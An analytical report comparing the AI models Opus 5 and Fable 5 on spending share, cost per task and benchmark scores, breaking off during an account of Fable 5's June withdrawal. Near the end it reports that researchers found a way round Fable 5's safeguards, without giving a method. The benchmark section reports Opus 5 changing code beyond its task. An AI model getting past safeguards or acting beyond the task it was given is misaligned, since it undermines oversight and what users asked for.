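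Fable 5's share in Ramp's data is only limited evidence against a mass departure to Opus 5. Nusca reported that the share had stalled at 11%, whereas a mass departure should have lowered it, but that 11% may be the July figure from Ramp's letter. Even if the share did hold steady in August, new customers could have replaced those who left for Opus 5. Fable 5's volume on Vercel's gateway was likewise the same before and after the withdrawal, although most of the teams behind it were new.

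Businesses switched to cheaper models that month, and many chose models cheaper than Opus 5. Roytburg reported from Ramp's data that frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Fable and Opus both count as frontier models, so a switch to Sonnet would lower that share, but a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5 wouldn't.

Most of Opus 5's early business therefore probably came from Opus 4.8. Opus 5 may still have hurt Fable 5, because it gave Opus 4.8 customers a better model without Fable 5's higher price. Fable 5 might have kept growing through August if Opus 5 had not appeared. Any sales it lost this way would not show up in spending shares, but they would matter to Anthropic, which earns half as much from a customer who chooses Opus 5 over Fable 5 if token use is the same.

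Customer-level records could show whether companies were upgrading from Opus 4.8 or trading down from Fable 5. The records would need each company's daily tokens and dollars by model from early July to the end of August, preferably for each application, since a company can upgrade one application while trading down on another. In an upgrade, Opus 4.8 tokens fall by about as much as Opus 5 tokens rise, and the bill stays roughly level. In a trade down, Fable 5 tokens fall and the bill for that work drops by about half. It would help a good deal just to know what share of Opus 5's revenue came from companies with no Fable 5 spending in July. Ramp could calculate that share from the data it imports, and Anthropic could calculate it from its own bills.

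Fable 5's lost growth is harder to measure. A drop after 24 July in the number of Opus 4.8 customers starting to use Fable 5 each week would not be enough to show that Opus 5 was the cause, because new customers usually become scarcer a few weeks after any launch. It would be better to compare companies that couldn't get Opus 5 straight away, for instance because their cloud supplier or their own approval process was slow, with similar companies that could. If the first group kept adopting Fable 5 while the second stopped, the difference would be a fair estimate of the business that Opus 5 took from Fable 5.

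## Price per token and the cost of a finished task

Opus 5's price per token is half of Fable 5's, but the two models often use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so the saving per task varies. In published tests, Opus 5 usually costs about half as much per task as Fable 5, but the figure ranges from just over a third to four fifths.

### How a bill builds up

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read and edit files and run commands. It may call the model dozens of times for one task, and each call resends the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a reference page for developers, lists four prices per million tokens: $5 for ordinary input, $6.25 for input that Anthropic also stores for five minutes, $0.50 for rereading stored text, and $25 for output.

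Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 50 calls. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 600 of them written by the model and the rest from files and command results. On Opus 5 the task costs about $3.15:

- Storing 118,000 tokens as they first come up costs $0.74.
- Rereading stored text, 3.3 million tokens in all, costs $1.67.
- Writing 30,000 tokens costs $0.75.

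Rereading has the lowest price and is still the largest item. Without storage, the same task would cost $18.

Fable 5's prices are double Opus 5's, so the same 50 calls would cost about $6.31. But if Fable 5 needed only 25 calls, the task would cost about $2.63, which is less than with Opus 5. Halving the number of calls cuts the cost by more than half because the conversation stays shorter, so the average call has less text to process.

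Real agents show the same pattern. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, runs a test called CursorBench on vague programming requests taken from real work. Cursor calculates costs from list prices, including the prices for storing and rereading text. For version 3.2 of the test, it published these results for the two models:

| Effort setting | Opus 5 score | Opus 5 cost per task | Fable 5 score | Fable 5 cost per task | Opus 5 cost as share of Fable 5's |
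|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.8% | $2.55 | 62.1% | $4.46 | 57% |
| Medium | 64.3% | $3.29 | 65.2% | $6.80 | 48% |
| High (default) | 66.7% | $3.91 | 66.5% | $8.77 | 45% |
| Extra high | 69.3% | $7.35 | 68.4% | $11.73 | 63% |
| Max | 70.0% | $8.23 | 70.5% | $17.32 | 48% |

At the max setting, Cursor counted about 62,000 tokens per task for Opus 5 and 104,000 for Fable 5. Even if these were all output tokens, they would account for only $1.55 of Opus 5's $8.23 cost per task and $5.18 of Fable 5's $17.32. The rest must have come from tokens not included in that count, presumably from input and rereading. At the extra high setting, Opus 5 lost some of its price advantage because it took 72 steps per task, compared with 56 for Fable 5.

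Raising the effort setting on Opus 5 from low to max more than tripled the cost of a task and raised the model's score by about seven points. Going from low to high added 3.9 points for an extra $1.36 per task, while going from high to max added 3.3 points for another $4.32.

The bill can also go up while the price per token stays the same. Most of Opus 5's early business came from Opus 4.8, which has the same token prices. At high effort on CursorBench, Opus 4.8 cost $3.15 per task and Opus 5 cost 24% more. Cursor counted fewer tokens for Opus 5, but Opus 5 took 48 steps instead of 33. A company that upgraded without changing the effort setting may therefore have got better work but a bigger bill. Lowering the setting could have given it better work for less money, since Opus 5 at low effort slightly outscored Opus 4.8 at max effort for less than half the cost. Anthropic's *Migration guide*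 recommends testing the effort settings again instead of keeping one chosen for an older model.

### If failures can be retried

The costs above are averages over all attempts, including the failures. A customer who keeps trying until the work is right needs the cost per successful task, which counts the failed attempts too:

cost per successful task = c / p

Here c is the average cost of an attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derive this from the fact that independent attempts with success rate p take 1/p tries on average. For the two models at max on CursorBench:

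- **Opus 5:** $8.23 / 0.700 ≈ $11.76
- **Fable 5:** $17.32 / 0.705 ≈ $24.57

At the default effort, the figures are $5.86 and $13.19. The success rates are so close that dividing by them hardly changes the comparison.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. When tasks vary in difficulty, it is usually less likely to succeed, because the easy tasks tend to be finished early and the hard ones are left. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have 10%. One attempt at each task completes half of them, for 2c per completed task. Retrying the failures once raises completion only to 59% and the average cost per completed task to about 2.5c. If every task had a 50% success rate, the retry would raise completion to 75% and the average cost would stay at 2c.

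Huang also measured the effect in records of the coding agent OpenHands working on 500 real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 59.7% at about $0.70 per fix. With up to four attempts, it fixed 70.0% at about $1.32 per fix. Each additional fix from the fourth attempt cost about $10. The $11.76 and $24.57 figures are therefore probably too low for a customer who retries until everything works, though the ratio between them may still be about right if both models fail on much the same tasks.

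The formula also assumes that noticing a failure costs nothing. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, instead adds the cost of human review to every attempt, at 20 seconds per image and $50 an hour. That comes to 28 cents. Reviewing code takes much longer. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each attempt, review adds $25, and the cost per successful task becomes:

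- **Opus 5:** ($8.23 + $25) / 0.700 ≈ $47
- **Fable 5:** ($17.32 + $25) / 0.705 ≈ $60

Fable 5 then costs only 26% more instead of twice as much. Companies that check all their AI's work by hand should care much less about token prices than companies with automatic tests.

### If there is only one attempt

Sometimes nobody catches the mistake in time, or there is no time to try again. If a failure then costs F, the expected cost of the task is:

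c + (1 − p)F

This is a simple version of a formula in Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, who also put a price on waiting. It assumes that a failure does the same damage whichever model made it. At max on CursorBench, the expected cost is $8.23 + 0.300F for Opus 5 and $17.32 + 0.295F for Fable 5. Fable 5 costs $9.09 more and fails half a percentage point less often, so the two break even at:

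F = $9.09 / 0.005 = $1,818

Fable 5 is worth its price on a single attempt only if a failure costs more than that. For comparison, Zellinger and Thomson estimate in a worked example that an error in medical diagnosis costs $333, based on malpractice payouts.

Below max, no value of F favours Fable 5 in this test, because Opus 5 always has a setting that scores higher for less money. If the choice is only between these two models, the best option depends on F as follows:

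- **Under about $35:** Opus 5 at low.
- **$35 to $131:** Opus 5 at high.
- **$131 to $1,818:** Opus 5 at max.
- **Over $1,818:** Fable 5 at max.

The last threshold is very uncertain, since it depends on a half-point gap and Cursor warns that small differences in score may be noise. If the true gap were two points in Fable 5's favour, the threshold would be about $455. If Opus 5 were the better model, there would be no threshold. The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an interview with the Cursor engineer who runs the evaluations, gives Fable 5's score at max as 72.9%, probably on an earlier version of CursorBench. That is 2.4 points above its score on version 3.2, or nearly five times the gap between the two models.

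Zellinger and Thomson concluded that businesses should usually buy the most powerful model available, because mistakes tend to cost far more than tokens. When a failure is expensive, a small improvement in accuracy pays for a lot of computing. But this advice applies only if the more expensive model is clearly more accurate. If Fable 5 had a ten-point lead, with costs unchanged, it would pay for itself once a failure cost $91. CursorBench shows almost no gap between the two models, so a company would need to find one in its own work for the argument to apply.

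A company that can detect failures could also try Opus 5 first and send only the failed tasks to Fable 5. At max, this would cost $8.23 + 0.30 × $17.32 ≈ $13.43 per task, compared with $17.32 for starting with Fable 5, assuming the failed tasks cost Fable 5 no more than average. Opus 5 would receive $8.23 of that spending and Fable 5 about $5.20. This approach would match Fable 5's own score if Fable 5 could solve one in 60 of the tasks that Opus 5 failed.

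### What a score of 70% means

Both formulas use the CursorBench score as the share of tasks completed. That would be wrong if the test gives partial credit, since a model could score 70% by getting most of every task right without finishing any.

The descriptions of the test don't settle whether it gives partial credit. The research group Epoch AI calls the result a "correctness score". *Composer 2 Technical Report*, by Cursor's own researchers Chan, Shalaby and colleagues (2026), calls it accuracy, averaged over several runs. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the grader is an AI agent that accepts more than one correct answer, but that doesn't mean it gives credit for partly correct ones. "Accuracy" suggests pass or fail, but the test includes code review and finding bugs, where it would be natural to give half marks for finding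 half the problems.

If the score includes partial credit, the share of tasks fully completed can't be higher than the score, so the true cost per successful task is at least as high as the figures above. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of how instructions affect AI agents, avoids this problem by dividing total cost by the number of full passes.

Partial credit could also make the difference between the models look smaller than it is. Suppose Opus 5 fully completed 55% of tasks and Fable 5 completed 60%. Their costs per successful task would be about $15 and $29, so Opus 5 would still be much cheaper for work that can be retried. But the break-even cost of a failure would drop from $1,818 to $182, so Fable 5 would make sense for much more of the work that allows only one attempt.

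### Other tests, and the complaints about token use

Anthropic published two more cost comparisons at launch. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. On Zapier's AutomationBench, which tests complete business tasks, Opus 5's pass rate was about 1.5 times the next-best model's at the same cost per task, so each success cost about two thirds as much by the c/p formula. That pass rate was still only 26.2%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a business would have to plan for failure on most tasks of this kind.

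Anthropic chose which comparisons to publish, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found a much smaller saving on AA-Briefcase, its own test of office work. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that at max, Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task and Fable 5 $22.30, a saving of 20% at half the token price. If the mix of input, rereading and output was similar, Opus 5 must have used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Fable 5. It also did better work. The Decoder reported that at high, Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task and still ranked above Fable 5.

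On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, Opus 5 at max cost about a quarter less per task than Fable 5, at $2.34 against $3.14 in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At lower effort settings, Artificial Analysis (2026) found at launch that Opus 5 fell just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on the balance of score and cost. On CursorBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra at max scored 64.9% for $2.89, a higher score at a lower cost than Opus 5 at medium.

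Users also complained about token use. Huxiu's *Opus 5冲上第一，还需要Fable 5吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported that some developers found Opus 5 overthought at high effort and strayed from their requests. One tester said it used a great many tokens and still didn't follow the instructions. These anecdotes date from the first day or so after launch, and old prompts may have caused some of the trouble. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so instructions to verify, written for earlier models, can make it check too much.

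Some of the extra tokens are reasoning that the user never sees. The visible answers are also longer than Opus 4.8's by default, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI. Several of the early customers Anthropic quoted reported using fewer tokens, including a trading firm that said Opus 5 used about a seventh of Opus 4.8's reasoning tokens. Token use could plausibly differ this much between workloads. The launch version of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* told developers that the effort setting matters more than on earlier models and that they should choose one for each workload.

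High effort is also slow. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second. If Cursor's count includes only output tokens, Opus 5 spends nearly 20 minutes generating text for a CursorBench task at max effort and about nine at high, not including the time to run commands. Customers can pay double for a fast mode that runs around 2.5 times as quickly. At max, that would add $8.23 to the average task and save about 12 minutes, which is worth it if the person waiting costs more than about $42 an hour. But in fast mode at max, Opus 5 costs almost as much per task as Fable 5 at normal speed.

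Heavy token use makes Opus 5 a worse bargain, but it also helps Opus 5 overtake Fable 5 in spending. At CursorBench's costs for default effort, businesses would have to give Opus 5 about 2.2 tasks for every Fable 5 task for it to match Fable 5 in spending. At AA-Briefcase's costs for max effort, they would have to give it only 1.25. Ramp's spending data can't show whether a model is doing more work or using more tokens on the same work.

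### When the more expensive model costs less

Fable 5 can be the cheaper choice for long, connected work in which an early error spoils everything after it. Suppose each step of a job costs $0.20 on Opus 5 and $0.40 on Fable 5, and that Opus 5 gets 97% of steps right and Fable 5 99%. These rates are invented for illustration. If every step has to be right and nobody finds an error until the end, the c/p formula gives:

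| Steps in the job | Opus 5: chance of success | Opus 5: cost per successful job | Fable 5: chance of success | Fable 5: cost per successful job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | $7.36 | 82% | $9.78 |
| 50 | 22% | $45.85 | 61% | $33.06 |

The two models cost the same per finished task at about 34 steps. On longer tasks, Opus 5 fails so often that its lower price doesn't make up for the cost of repeated attempts.

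The result depends on errors going unnoticed. If a test caught each mistake immediately and the agent redid only that step, the 50-step job would cost about $10.31 on Opus 5 and $20.20 on Fable 5. A company with long jobs can therefore pay for the more reliable model or build better checks into the job, and the checks might well be cheaper.

Nate Schmidt, the Cursor engineer in Anthropic's interview, described asking an earlier Claude Opus model to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon. The model ran for more than twelve hours without succeeding. Its rocket kept running out of fuel in orbit, and when the model added more, the rocket was too heavy to leave the atmosphere. Fable 5 flew a trial mission into orbit to collect data, used the data to adjust its approach, and landed on the moon after a couple of hours. This is one informal trial, published by the company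 that sells Fable 5, and the Opus model was older than Opus 5. It still shows how a low price per token can be of no benefit if the model never finishes the task.

Later results also suggest that longer tasks favour the more expensive model on score. Cursor added long projects to CursorBench in version 4.0. In the version 4.1 results, Fable 5.2 at max led Opus 5.5 at max by 3.2 points, compared with half a point between their predecessors. Fable 5.2 cost $48.11 per task and Opus 5.5 cost $11.88, so a failure would still have to cost over $1,100 to justify using Fable 5.2 for a single attempt. Because these are newer models, the lead may have grown for reasons unrelated to task length.

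Schmidt says someone who already knows how to get from A to B may not need Fable 5, but someone with no idea where B is should use it. Schmidt's team gives routine work to faster, lighter models and saves Fable 5 for the hardest problems. A company that followed this approach could be very happy with Fable 5 and still spend more on Opus 5.

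## How the two models compare on tests

Whether Opus 5 is more capable than Fable 5 depends on the kind of work. In tests, Opus 5 did better at office tasks and operating a computer, roughly tied at coding, and scored lower on factual knowledge. Fable 5 probably kept an advantage on long projects where progress is hard to check, though the evidence for that is limited.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, reported that the new model beat Fable 5 on most benchmarks. That is correct by count. The results summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing and safety document released with Opus 5, has 14 scores for both models, and Opus 5 is ahead on nine.

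| Test | What the model does | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Technical work through a command line | 43.3% | 33.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across many apps | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional documents, slides and spreadsheets | 1861 | 1747 |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 1720 | 1574 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Software fixes described partly in images | 59.4% | 54.1% |
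| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software fixes in nine programming languages | 89.5% | 86.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions, with web search and code | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | The same questions, by reasoning alone | 56.3% | 56.5% |
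| FrontierCode 1.1 | Changes to open-source software | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software fixes across several files | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' questions and paperwork | 59.8% | 66.0% (Mythos 5) |

Five of the gaps are smaller than one point. Excluding those, Opus 5 leads on eight tests and trails on one, where it loses to Mythos 5, the less filtered version of Fable 5. But Anthropic chose the tests, and they include little of the work on which Fable 5 is supposed to be stronger.

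### The clearest leads

Frontier-Bench v0.1 has 74 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proof. The model works on its own by typing commands, and the score is its average pass rate. In one task, Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part as a 3D model from a drawing that it had no direct way to view. It wrote an image-processing program to recover the shapes from the pixels. Anthropic says no competing model solved the task in five attempts with the same setup.

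The Frontier-Bench scores in the table come from Harbor, a testing project run by the team that made the benchmark. Anthropic also ran the test, using different agent software, and got 44.4% for Opus 5 and 33.7% for Fable 5. Each model attempted each of the 74 tasks five times, for a total of 370 attempts, so rerunning the same tasks should change either score by only two or three points. A lead of about ten points is very unlikely to be due to chance, although a different set of tasks could give a different gap.

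Some outlets gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.7%, which is Anthropic's result, and others gave 21.1%, which is Harbor's. The personal blog mejba.me noticed the discrepancy but guessed that the model had run at different effort settings.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.5% on "Terminal-Bench 3.0", which it describes as a test of business workflows. This is almost certainly Frontier-Bench under another name. The Terminal-Bench page describes version 3.0 as a set of 74 tasks and lists Fable 5 at 33.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Opus 4.8 at 21.1%, which all match Harbor's Frontier-Bench results in the system card. The description of business workflows fits AutomationBench, which the article covers in its next sentence. The article's Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench scores for Opus 5 are both 0.2 points higher than the system card's, so they may come from a slightly different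 version of Anthropic's results.

AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, puts the model inside a simulated company with 47 apps and gives it one instruction. The model has to find the right functions, follow company policies and avoid planted distractions. It passes only if every required change is correct at the end. Zapier keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them.

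GDPval-AA v2 covers 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis has judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5's 114-point lead means judges would prefer its work to Fable 5's about 66% of the time.

The effort setting makes a bigger difference than the choice between these two models. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that moving from low to max effort raised Opus 5's GDPval-AA rating by 407 points and used about eight times as many output tokens. A company running Opus 5 at low effort could therefore get worse office work than one running Fable 5 at max.

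### The missing ARC-AGI-3 score

Opus 5's most striking launch result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games with no instructions. The model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with human players. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous official record, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

Fable 5 has no official score on this test. *Results*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, leaves the space blank. The models are close on the foundation's two older tests, which use still puzzles instead of games. Fable 5 leads 98.5% to 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and Opus 5 leads 90.4% to 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

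The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives an unofficial ARC-AGI-3 score of around 20% for "Fable-class" models, which it attributes to ARC Prize. If that score applies to Fable 5, Opus 5 scored about one and a half times as high, a large lead but much smaller than fourfold. The figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's launch announcement, which put Opus 5's score at three times the next-best model's, unless Anthropic was counting only official scores.

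The comparison with Sol also depends heavily on the test setup. In the official setup, Sol lost its reasoning after every move. When OpenAI reran the games with settings that let Sol keep its reasoning between moves and summarise old parts of the game, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind as fair if they are open to all customers and the company reports them. The fivefold change is a good reason to treat both models' official scores as partly a result of the test setup.

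It is also unclear how far the gain carries over to other games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of interactive puzzles called Witness, scored Opus 5 at 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with familiar mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a weak result on one game could be an isolated lapse and that the results did not rule out broader gains in reasoning. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

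Newer models have since nearly solved the official test. Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

### Near ties, and what tools change

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written to be hard even for specialists. A grading model marks each answer right or wrong. Fable 5 led by 0.2 points (five questions) without tools, and Opus 5 led by 0.8 points (20 questions) when the models could search the web and run code. Chance can move a score on a test of this size by about a point, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better. Artificial Analysis ran the exam itself and also found the two models level.

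Huxiu argued from the reversal that Fable 5 has more raw ability, while Opus 5 is better at searching, using tools and checking results. Five questions are too few to support that, but the system card has other relevant results. BenchCAD asks a model to write code that reproduces a mechanical part shown in pictures, and scores how closely the two shapes overlap, from 0 to 1. Without tools, Mythos 5 led slightly, 0.378 to 0.366. When the models could run their code and inspect the result, Opus 5 led 0.821 to 0.678.

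GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, showed the opposite pattern. Opus 5 scored higher without tools (83.4% to 81.8%), and Mythos 5 scored higher with them (87.3% to 85.5%). Opus 5 seems to benefit most from tools when it can use them to see its mistakes, as in BenchCAD, but this is a guess based on two tests.

FrontierCode 1.1 is a coding test from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, basing them on real changes to those projects. The model gets a description of the problem and has to produce a finished change without help. Cognition scores the change with hidden tests and a rubric for code quality, because a maintainer might reject working code that is badly written or does more than was asked.

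Opus 5 got its best score, 53.4%, at medium effort, and did worse above high effort. There it tended to improve code unrelated to the task, and the grader took points off. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task fixed most of these cases, but it reported the score without that instruction. A business that adds the instruction might therefore get better results from Opus 5 than the tie with Fable 5 suggests, while raising the effort without it could make results worse.

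The HealthBench Professional result depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes long answers. The 59.8% in the table includes a length penalty. Before the penalty, Opus 5 scored 73.4% and Mythos 5 scored 70.3%. Opus 5 covered more of what doctors wanted to see, but used many more words. The penalized score matters more for readers who are short of time.

Fable 5 also led on a legal test from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. The model gets a file of emails, templates and client documents, and a task counts as done only if the result meets every criterion on an expert's list. On Harvey's private tasks, Fable 5 completed 13.3% and Opus 5 completed 11.7%, according to mejba.me. Opus 5 met 94.1% of the individual criteria, so when it failed a task, it had typically missed only a few. A law firm would need someone to check either model's work.

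### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. At launch, Opus 5 at max effort scored 61, Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Claims that Opus 5 ranked first among all models are based on this one-point lead.

Opus 5's one-point lead is too small to show that it is the more capable model. Artificial Analysis called the two "effectively tied" and gave no margin of error. Because the scores are rounded, 61 and 60 could represent 60.5 and 60.4. Changes to the index can also move scores by more than the lead. By September, Artificial Analysis listed the same Opus 5 at 63. Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, when the index had ten tests, so comparing that with Opus 5's July score would wrongly suggest that Fable 5 was four points ahead.

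The two models also have different strengths, which the average doesn't show. Opus 5 led on agentic office work, but Fable 5 had more factual knowledge, as Artificial Analysis had expected because it is the larger class of model. Opus 5's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. A company that needs reliable facts without a search tool has good reason to prefer Fable 5, even though it ranks second on the index.

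Anthropic makes a similar calculation using Epoch AI's method, which estimates a model's general ability from many tests, allowing for the difficulty of each. Opus 5's estimate was 162.1, from 40 tests, and Mythos 5's was 161.3, from 67. The 95% confidence intervals are about four or five points either way, so this is another tie. This comparison is better than the index in one respect, because it uses far more tests.

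### How far to trust the scores

Anthropic published most of these results to sell a model, and it ran many of the tests itself. But three outside organizations, Harbor, Zapier and Artificial Analysis, produced the scores for the tests with the largest leads, which were Frontier-Bench, AutomationBench, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Bias in Anthropic's own testing therefore can't explain those four leads, although Artificial Analysis was not fully independent, because it tested before the launch with Anthropic's support.

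Effort settings are a more serious problem. Most of the Opus 5 scores are at max, but the FrontierCode score is at medium and the ARC-AGI-3 score is at high, the only setting ARC Prize had time to test. Picking a model's best setting after seeing all the results also slightly overstates its performance, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. Since high is the default on both models, many customers don't get either model's best result.

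Most tests used five or fewer attempts per task. That is enough to trust a ten-point gap on Frontier-Bench, but not a gap of less than a point on DeepSWE, which has only 113 tasks.

Some of Fable 5's scores also include fallback answers from Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in June's Intelligence Index. If the share was similar in July, Fable 5 would have needed to beat Opus 4.8 by only 12 or 13 points on those tasks to close its one-point gap with Opus 5.

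The filters affected more of Fable 5's attempts on Frontier-Bench, 26% in Anthropic's run, but they are less likely to explain the result there. To catch up with Opus 5, the pass rate on those attempts would have needed to be about 41 percentage points higher. If Opus 4.8 passed them at its usual rate of 19%, Fable 5 would have needed to pass 60%. It passed about 39% of the attempts it finished alone.

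### Long autonomous projects

The best evidence that Fable 5 is stronger on long projects comes from an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and run a protein-design project without help. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to another that is almost identical.

Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran Opus 5 twice, once at max effort and once at high. One run produced 17 unranked designs after it gave up trying to tell the two proteins apart. The other produced no designs and gave no output during its last eight hours. In both runs, Opus 5 got stuck building and debugging ways to check results it didn't have yet.

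The difference in outcome is large, but it comes from three runs of one project. Anthropic also used an early version of Opus 5, and the final model may do better. Fable 5's filters might block some biology work of this kind, so customers could not count on it to match Mythos 5's result.

A second experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern. The models had to predict laboratory measurements for RNA sequences and design new sequences that would score well. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 when the models had two hours and no earlier work to build on, but slightly worse on all but one measure when they had 24 hours and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from. Anthropic took this as a sign that Opus 5 gains less from repeated analysis and improvement.

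Long projects in other fields did not favour Fable 5:

- **AA-Briefcase** simulates office projects that would take several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Opus 5 led by 146 points in July, and September's ratings imply a lead of about 113.
- **ProgramBench** gives the model a finished program without its source code and asks for a new version that behaves the same way. Over five sessions of up to a million tokens each, Opus 5 went from passing 83% of hidden tests to 93%, and Mythos 5 from 84% to 93%.
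- **DeepSWE**, the set of long software tasks in the table, was close to a tie.

Length alone therefore can't explain the difference between the models. Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 5 excels at well-defined tasks with a clear way to check the answer, and struggles with open-ended research where checking is difficult. ProgramBench fits this well, because a model can compare its program with the original at any time. AA-Briefcase fits less well, because good analysis in an office project is harder to verify. But the projects still require specific documents, and Opus 5 does not have to decide what each project should be.

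Opus 5 also seems to show the same habit in the protein runs and on FrontierCode, checking and improving things beyond what the task needs. This lowers its score somewhat on a short coding task, where a sentence in the prompt mostly fixes the problem, but it can use up all the time on a 24-hour project. Nobody has shown that the same sentence would have fixed the protein runs.

Users' reports mostly favour Fable 5 for the hardest work, but many compare it with older models. Osmani, in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, called it the most capable model for real work and described how it fixed a bug that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed. CodingFleet quotes Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, saying that Fable 5 "opened up a class of long-horizon problems" beyond earlier models. Both comments predate Opus 5. They show that Fable 5 was a big improvement on Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 was also a big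 improvement on that model.

People who had used both models saw a smaller difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, had no problems with Opus 5 but preferred Fable 5 when it was available, and recommended Fable 5 for the most complex tasks. Cursor told Anthropic that Opus 5 was just below Fable 5 and behaved in many of the same ways. Huxiu concluded that Fable 5 was still better at complex planning and long autonomous tasks, though a pseudonymous developer it interviewed found Opus 5 a good substitute after running out of Fable 5 credits. These opinions date from around the launch of Opus 5, when few people could have finished many long projects with it.

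### Why Anthropic said only "comes close"

Anthropic says in its launch announcement that Opus 5 "comes close to the frontier intelligence" of Fable 5, and in the system card that it is "not more capable overall". This wording is surprisingly modest, given that Opus 5 has the better record on Anthropic's own list of tests. Anthropic did not explain it, but the company had at least three reasons to be careful.

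First, "overall" covers more than the work most businesses buy. Opus 5 was behind Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into working attacks and at long biology projects. Those abilities are very important in a safety document, though they may matter little to a company automating its invoices.

The comparison also mattered under Anthropic's safety rules. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, so it limited its biology testing to automated tests and skipped expert trials with human participants. That decision would have been hard to justify if Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most capable model. The protein experiment gives the judgment some support, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge.

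There was also a commercial reason. Few customers would keep paying double for Fable 5 if Anthropic told them the cheaper model was better.

Anthropic's own use of the model also suggests that the test scores did not reflect a large practical advance. The system card says that if Opus 5 were much better than Mythos 5 at AI research, Anthropic would expect its staff to have taken it up more than they had. The staff had access to both models and were not choosing between them based on published prices.

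## Safety filters, the June withdrawal and data rules

Test scores compare the two models under conditions many customers never had. Fable 5 was withdrawn from sale three days after its launch and returned with stricter filters. Anthropic also stored what business customers sent to the model, and subscribers could use it only within limits. Opus 5 had lighter filters and none of the other restrictions.

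### The withdrawal and the terms of return

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called Trump administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

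The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

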